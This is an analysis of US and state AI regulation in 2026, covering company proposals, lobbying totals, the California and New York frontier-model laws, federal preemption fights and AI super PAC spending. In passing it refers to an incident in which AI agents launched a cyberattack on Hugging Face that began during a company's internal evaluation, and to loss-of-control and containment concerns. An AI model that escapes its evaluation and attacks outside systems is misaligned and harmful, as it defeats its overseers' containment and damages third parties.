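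| Risk assessment | Require an assessment each time a company begins training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Have agencies or licensed outsiders test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks, and let the government block a model that fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors roughly an employee's access to safety practices at every frontier developer |
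| Speed limits on self-improvement | Keep AI from improving itself without people, for instance through a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build later ones |
| Pacing | Moderate the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry |

The second element goes further than Amodei's June proposal, which would have let the government stop the release of a model. It would also let the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally, after a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This matters because the attack on Hugging Face began in a company's own evaluation, which a law about releases would not have covered.

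Amodei wrote that no one should trust large tech companies to regulate themselves, since one company that defects can put the public at risk. He answered the usual objection about China by asking for more restrictions on it: strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, no remote access to data centers, better protection of model weights, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers. These measures might preserve America's lead while its companies slow down. Some would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, so his support for them is weak evidence of the company's motives.

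Altman and Brockman made a different proposal the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

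A limit of this kind needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words.

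Perplexity is a reasonable starting point because it takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve. But two models with the same score can have very different abilities, because later training and better tools can make a model good at hacking without improving its predictions of text. The score also depends on the text used for testing, so all developers would need to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI would instead base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

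Amodei mainly wants to limit how fast AI improves, while OpenAI wants to limit how capable it becomes. Each approach suits the company proposing it. A limit on speed that applied equally to everyone would keep the companies in roughly their present order, with Anthropic first. A limit on capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. This doesn't show that either company chose its proposal for that reason, but a legislator drafting a bill should expect the companies to disagree over the details.

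Other companies joined in. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That description fits the White House better than it fits Anthropic's main rivals.

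David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture caused much of the chill in Congress. Part of his argument is that a developer with "a single model family" can absorb fixed costs most easily because it pays for one set of tests. But many businesses adapt small models to their own needs, and if each version needed its own assessment and audit, the cost could easily exceed the model's value.

The best reply to Sacks is that Amodei's five elements are meant for frontier models and the companies that build them, so they would not cover an insurer that trains a small model to sort claims. The safety advocates' reply that small models are risky too weakens this one, because if Congress extended the law to small models for that reason, Sacks would be right about the costs. His objection is therefore a good reason to write a narrow law but a weak reason to have no law.

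### How far the warning got

The effect of Coxon's warning shrank at each stage of the legislative process.

| Stage | Result by early December 2026 | What Coxon's warning contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 169 million views in five days; dozens of members calling for action | Most of the timing |
| Proposals | Calls for a special session and a select committee; a promised bill to ban superintelligence | Urgency, and some new ideas about procedure |
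| Committee work | A select committee under discussion, which Democrats could create in January | A stronger case for the committee, which Lieu had also pitched privately |
| Votes | A planned House vote on data centers and energy costs | Nothing, since Johnson's bill was about electricity |
| Law | No new federal statute on AI safety | Nothing yet |

The effect of Coxon's warning is hard to separate from that of the incident because he relied on the incident, telling Mills that the summer's cyberattacks had made the danger evident. But the two came seven weeks apart, so the responses can be compared. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed adding containment language to the FRONTIER Act. After Coxon's posts, dozens of members of Congress spoke up in three days. Like Sanders, they mostly cited what insiders believed rather than what the agents had done at Hugging Face.

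But the comparison exaggerates Coxon's effect. Congress usually spends August away from Washington, so members had fewer chances to respond to the attack, and METR's account of it appeared only in late August. Coxon also wasn't the only person giving warnings that week. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety.

It seems most likely that the attack made the warning believable and that the warning gave politicians an occasion to speak. Leike's resignation in 2024 followed no comparable attack and got far less attention. Coxon said the response showed that the moment was "ripe". But models had also become far more capable since 2024, and Coxon's colleagues had backed him in public, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the Hugging Face attack.

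The attack influenced people's proposals more clearly than the warning did. Amodei named the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown, and Subramanyam's language was about containing agents. The bills Liccardo wanted the House to debate were not responses to Coxon either, and legislators had the FRONTIER Act ready before he resigned. He gave its supporters a reason to demand a vote but did not persuade the Speaker to hold one.

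The demands stalled with the majority leadership. The election calendar partly explains this, since a House with one week of work left was unlikely to pass a complicated bill. But the recess ended on November 9, and VandeHei and Allen wrote on December 2 that there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The opposition of Johnson and Trump explains the inaction in those three weeks better than the calendar does. The election results also gave Democrats a reason to wait, because from January they could write a bill on their own terms.

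A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told the Associated Press in November that AI would be "a top priority of the new Democratic majority". Steven Cohen, who teaches public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress enacted. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans had seen the consequences of their inaction and might cooperate. If Cohen is right, supporters of a law will need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override the veto, assuming everyone votes. Democrats will need many Republican votes to reach those totals, and only a handful of Republicans spoke up in the week after Coxon resigned.

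## How lobbying and campaign money change the bills

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects and bills they lobbied on, and which parts of the government they contacted. They don't have to say which side they took. The reports also leave out lobbying in the states, most advertising, and gifts to think tanks, so the totals understate what companies spend on influence.

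*Capitol Hill Climbing*, by cainhillier, describes lobbyists giving congressional staff policy briefs, small changes to technical definitions and even draft bills, then telling clients which members are likely to help. Changing a definition can exempt companies from a bill without deleting any of its duties. For example, if a bill covers companies with more than $100 million in revenue, raising the threshold to $500 million exempts some of them from the whole bill.

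Companies also work through trade associations, which let them oppose a bill without having to defend that position alone. They send written comments to agencies that are drafting rules. They or their executives can also give money to a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Issue One, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules on money in politics and on large technology companies, adds up the federal lobbying reports. Its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* covers 2025, and its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure for Anthropic comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

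| Federal lobbying | All of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.99 million |
| Alphabet | $16.62 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |

These six companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Meta remained the biggest spender in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

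Lobbying reports don't divide spending by subject, so nobody can calculate from them what a company spent on any one bill. Meta's large total therefore doesn't mean that it fights AI safety bills harder than anyone else. Axios reports that its lobbyists also worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy. Anthropic lobbied on safety standards, export controls, military purchasing and AI in health care. It had an urgent reason to lobby that quarter, because in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which led it to take its models offline.

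Frontier developers have become much more active in lobbying. Anthropic and OpenAI both set company records for quarterly lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026, at $1.6 million and $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Many other industries also lobby on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

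Lobbying spending kept rising after the attack on Hugging Face. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts their third-quarter total at about $7.5 million, which would mean about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted outside lobbying firms' fees twice, since the companies' own totals already include them. POGO's growth rate is probably more reliable than its total.

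### What studies of industry influence have found

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
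| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of the information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too much over others. David Sacks makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wants strong rules so that rivals can't keep up. Both could happen. Bills that get weaker under industry pressure would support the experts' concern, while bills that get harder for small companies to comply with would support Sacks's.

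Seventeen interviews can show what worries specialists but not how often companies succeed. An expert may also mention agenda-setting because the idea is familiar rather than because they have seen it change a bill.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examines public comments, which companies and anyone else may send when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests about AI from 10 agencies. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. On a hand-labeled test set, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form.

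Tran and colleagues found that a business comment of typical length cited only about four sources. Comments of the same length from universities cited 2.4 times as many, and those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. These findings contrast with earlier research, which warned that companies could gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical material, a tactic known as information capture. Trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

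Over half of the commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of them, including companies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all such citations. Among the cited research works whose authors' affiliations Tran and colleagues could check, 40% of universities' citations were to their own work, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures contradict the statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses differed in that 64% of their self-citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

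The study is good evidence that companies don't submit large numbers of references in their comments to agencies. It is weaker evidence about how much they influence agencies, because counting citations misses a company's unpublished knowledge. An AI developer could describe its own unreleased test results in one page without footnotes, and an agency might learn more from that page than from a university's 40 references. The researchers also couldn't measure whether comments changed any rules, since many of the proposals have not led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

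### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California provides a better test because its legislature passed two bills on the same subject a year apart, both written by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The state legislature passed a strict version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it.

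| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million training models above 10^26 operations | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
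| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

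SB 1047 would also have made large computing centers check who was renting enough capacity to train a powerful model. SB 53 dropped that requirement too. As introduced in March 2025, the RAISE Act required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed both provisions before passing it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030, but the final version did not.

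The provisions that survived in both states mostly require disclosure. A developer must write down how it handles catastrophic risk, publish the plan and report serious incidents. If it decides that a dangerous model is safe enough to release, neither law lets the state stop it. The fines are also small for the largest companies. A $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

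OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI. Anthropic first asked for changes, including removing most penalties that applied before any harm had occurred and dropping a proposed state agency. Wiener accepted much of this, and Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he did not endorse it. Anthropic's critics on both sides tend to leave out that the company helped weaken the strictest bill before cautiously supporting it.

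Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements, and welcomed the law after he signed it. Meta called the law a positive step. In New York, Anthropic's Jack Clark worried that the RAISE Act as passed was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, but both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the signed version. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that a handful of large technology companies had increased their spending on AI lobbying in the state since 2023, and that Anthropic first registered there in July 2025, a month after the bill passed.

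None of this proves that lobbying caused the changes. Newsom had his own reasons to avoid a law that the state's most important industry disliked. Eight members of Congress from California also asked him to veto SB 1047, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 largely followed their recommendations on transparency.

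Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he later signed, doesn't cover smaller models either. It kept the same threshold of computing power and exempted companies with lower revenue from the main duties. SB 53's lighter burden on developers explains his change of mind better than concern about small models does.

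### Whether the thresholds protect small rivals

The size thresholds offer a way to check the claim that large developers want these laws because the laws crush startups. One imaginary company earns $50 million a year and spends $5 million adapting another company's open model. A second has no revenue yet but has raised enough to spend $200 million training its own frontier model. A third earns $10 billion a year and trains several frontier models.

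| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup adapting an open model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New frontier developer without revenue | All duties | Lighter duties, such as reporting incidents | All duties | Exempt from the main duties |
| Established frontier developer | All duties | All duties | All duties | All duties |

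The first company is the kind that Sacks usually defends, and none of the four versions applies to it. SB 53 counts the computing power a developer itself uses, so a startup that improves a downloaded model does not take on the duties of the developer that trained it. The second company is the more serious threat to OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the versions would have burdened it as heavily as its established rivals. If the leading companies had wanted to keep out new frontier developers, they should have preferred those two versions. Most of those companies instead opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI and Anthropic praised the version of the RAISE Act that burdens newcomers least.

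This is strong evidence against regulatory capture in Sacks's sense, at least for these two laws. It fits the fears of Wei's experts much better, since each bill lost duties before it was signed. It also matches Ball's observation that the wider technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

The thresholds could stop working, though. As computing gets cheaper, training a model above 10^26 operations will eventually cost much less than $100 million, and only the revenue test will exempt small developers from the main duties. But better training methods let companies build dangerous models with fewer operations, so a law with a fixed threshold could fail to cover the models it was written for.

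### OpenAI and the European Union

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The same month, he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but he took this back within days. In June, *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the previous year. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, even though customers might put it to risky uses. A high-risk label would have brought heavy duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

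The text that the European Parliament approved that month created a separate, lighter set of duties for foundation models instead of treating every general-purpose model as high-risk. OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but so did Google and Microsoft, which had made similar arguments. The distinction also had a good case on its merits, since the same model can write birthday poems or sort job applications.

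Altman asked the Senate to license the most capable models, while OpenAI asked Brussels not to place strict duties on all general-purpose models regardless of ability. These requests are less contradictory than they look, because the licensing would apply only to the most capable models. But Altman made his request in public and OpenAI made its request in private, so listeners in Washington heard about only the regulation that OpenAI favored. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) describes OpenAI's later lobbying in the United States as "a far cry" from when Altman came to Washington to support broad rules.

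Smaller companies also lobbied effectively in the EU. The French startup Mistral and the German startup Aleph Alpha warned that binding duties on foundation models would hold back European challengers, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with self-regulation. The final act was a compromise that places light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on models that pose a systemic risk. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose such a risk.

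In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the remaining requirements of the EU's AI Act. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. EU lawmakers agreed to the delay. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, so industry pressure was not the only reason for it.

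The delay did not postpone the duties on the most capable models, which began to apply in August 2025. The rules that address catastrophe went ahead, while people whom today's AI might unfairly turn down for a job or a loan must wait longer for protection. This partly supports critics who say that present harms get less priority than catastrophic risks, though European manufacturers and software companies had more to gain from the delay than the frontier developers who warn about extinction did.

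### Preemption in Washington

State laws gave companies a reason to want a federal law, or at least a federal ban on the state ones. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, with no federal rules in exchange. Large technology companies backed the ban, and Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times*. Minkin reports in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* that eight technology companies spent a combined $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year.

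On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups had fought it, and a compromise to shorten it to five years had collapsed the day before. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was, because even its main sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clear he would lose. Still, a lobbying effort by some of the richest companies in the world failed when the question was simple and the opponents came from both parties.

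Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws and asked for a proposal for Congress. A president can't cancel a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, so Issue One goes too far when it writes that the order "imposed a moratorium on AI regulation".

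The next attempt to override state AI laws offered federal oversight in return. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws for three years instead of ten. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

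The draft is stricter on frontier developers than California's SB 53 in at least one way, because it requires outside audits and SB 53 does not. The draft applies mainly to companies that build frontier models and leaves out most that only use them (PYMNTS, *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition*, 2026), so it would spare the small businesses in Sacks's argument. But labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

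The draft's effect depends largely on what counts as a law about developing AI. Suppose a state requires the maker of hiring software to test it for racial bias before selling it. The maker could argue that this is a rule on development, which the draft would suspend, while the state could argue that it is a rule on hiring and stays in force. Companies with good lawyers would have three years to win that argument. The draft could therefore strengthen federal oversight of catastrophic risk while weakening some people's protection against present harms.

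In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI in September but thought they might not act quickly.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Block most state AI regulation for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Require audits of frontier developers; override state laws on AI development for three years | Draft released in June; not enacted |
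| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Require a way for people to slow or shut down AI systems | Not enacted |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Promised in September; not enacted |

The kill switch bill revives a duty that California dropped after the veto of SB 1047. It also has the broadest appeal of the four bills, because a lawmaker can support an off switch without wanting AI to slow down. Sanders and Casar's proposal would cost the companies far more and is much less likely to become law.

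Unpassed bills will expire in January, so House Democrats' plans after the November elections depend mostly on the next Congress. Their majority can then set up the select committee that Ted Lieu has proposed and draft its own bills. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the states' different rules to survive the change of control but thinks the change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democrats will have less reason to give up state laws in return for a weak federal standard.

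### Super PACs and the midterm elections

Companies that expect Congress to write AI rules also try to influence who sits in it. The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife. The PAC supports a single national framework and opposes state laws it considers burdensome. Meta set up its own super PACs. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a political committee supporting President Trump, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

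Money on the other side comes largely from Anthropic. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that the company gave Public First Action $40 million in two donations, the second in late July. Public First Action is a nonprofit that funds allied super PACs, though Earle calls it a super PAC. The group supports candidates from both parties who want AI safeguards. Anthropic's $40 million is more than eleven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, so its lobbying reports don't show most of its political spending.

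Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The center wants stricter campaign finance rules. If its total includes all of Anthropic's $40 million, roughly a fifth of the money came from a company asking for more regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's contribution makes that claim false, though most of the money probably is on that side.

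The two sides opposed each other in a June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, in which Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Groups linked to Anthropic put $10 million into the race, including $3 million from Public First Action, while Leading the Future attacked him. One of its ads criticized his past work for the data company Palantir, an issue unrelated to AI safety law. Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

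In November, the AI industry's side lost its biggest general election bet, which was in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

The fullest count of AI campaign spending also includes cryptocurrency, an industry that spends heavily on elections and shares some donors with AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that most races the two industries spent on were for safe seats their candidates were always going to win. By the morning after the election, news organizations had called twelve of the competitive races, and the side backed by the industries' super PACs had lost nine. Across those twelve races, the super PACs had spent $74.7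 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

A super PAC can easily build an impressive record by backing likely winners. Suppose it backs 16 candidates in safe seats, each with a 98% chance of winning, and four in races that could go either way. It should expect to win about 18 of the 20 even if its ads don't change a single vote. It can then tell legislators that 90% of its candidates won. Donors may also back likely winners to have friends in office, in which case the expected victory prompts the donation.

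For the same reason, the losses in November don't prove that the money was useless. If each of the twelve competitive races had been a coin flip, the backed side would have won three or fewer about 7% of the time. But the races weren't independent, because Democrats did well nationally, which hurt many of the industry's candidates at once. Some of them might have lost by more without the ads.

In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt compared House races in which the same two candidates ran against each other more than once, so that differences in their talent would matter less. He found that extra campaign spending had very little effect on the vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached a similar conclusion in 2018 from field experiments on persuasion in general elections. They found more sign of an effect in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. That evidence suggests AI money was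 more likely to matter in Bores's primary than in November, but both sides spent heavily in the primary, and no one can know how it would have gone without that money.

A super PAC can also influence legislators without winning elections. An assemblyman in another state who was considering a bill like the RAISE Act might look at what happened to Bores and decide not to sponsor it. A bill dropped for that reason would not appear in a super PAC's record of wins and losses. Campaign Legal Center argues that AI donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which has used campaign money and lobbying together to resist strict oversight. The November results make super PAC spending less frightening, but a legislator in a close primary may still not want to risk becoming a target.

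### Lobbying as expertise

Companies defend their lobbying by arguing that lawmakers need their expertise. A legislator who wants to require tests for biological risk must decide what the tests should measure, how long they should take and when in training to run them, and the people with experience of this mostly work for frontier developers. Some changes to the California bills probably improved them by drawing on this experience, since a rule that developers cannot follow doesn't protect anyone.

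Ball adds that interest groups besides AI companies would also try to influence a central regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all have reasons to want AI kept out of their work. If AI companies did not lobby the regulator, these groups would have more influence over the rules, and the rules might be worse for the public.

Dickinson answers that policymakers who know how little they understand turn to dominant technology companies, which "are not disinterested". A company can be truthful and still choose which facts to share. For example, it might explain in detail why an audit would be expensive but never mention a test result that made the audit look necessary.

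Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more evidence before regulating AI with the way tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research while their products did harm. They also report that a prominent article on "science- and evidence-based" AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. The paper proposes first passing laws that produce evidence by requiring companies to document and report what they find. Casper and his coauthors had criticized the veto of SB 1047, but SB 53 is close to the kind of law they propose.

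The comparison with tobacco is unfair to some people who ask for evidence, because uncertainty about AI is often real. But the critics are right that a company can't reasonably ask lawmakers to wait for evidence while opposing the duty to disclose it. Tran and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in business comments, which offered fewer sources than those of almost every other group.

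The argument that lobbying informs lawmakers is strongest for technical briefings and weakest for campaign money. A senator may learn something from a lobbyist who explains how a safety test works, but an attack ad about an opponent's old job shows only that opposing the industry can hurt a candidate. Wei and colleagues recommend building independently funded technical expertise inside government and civil society so that officials can check what companies tell them. This would let legislators keep the useful part of lobbying, but it wouldn't limit super PACs. Congress can't easily do that because the Supreme Court treats independent political spending as protected speech.
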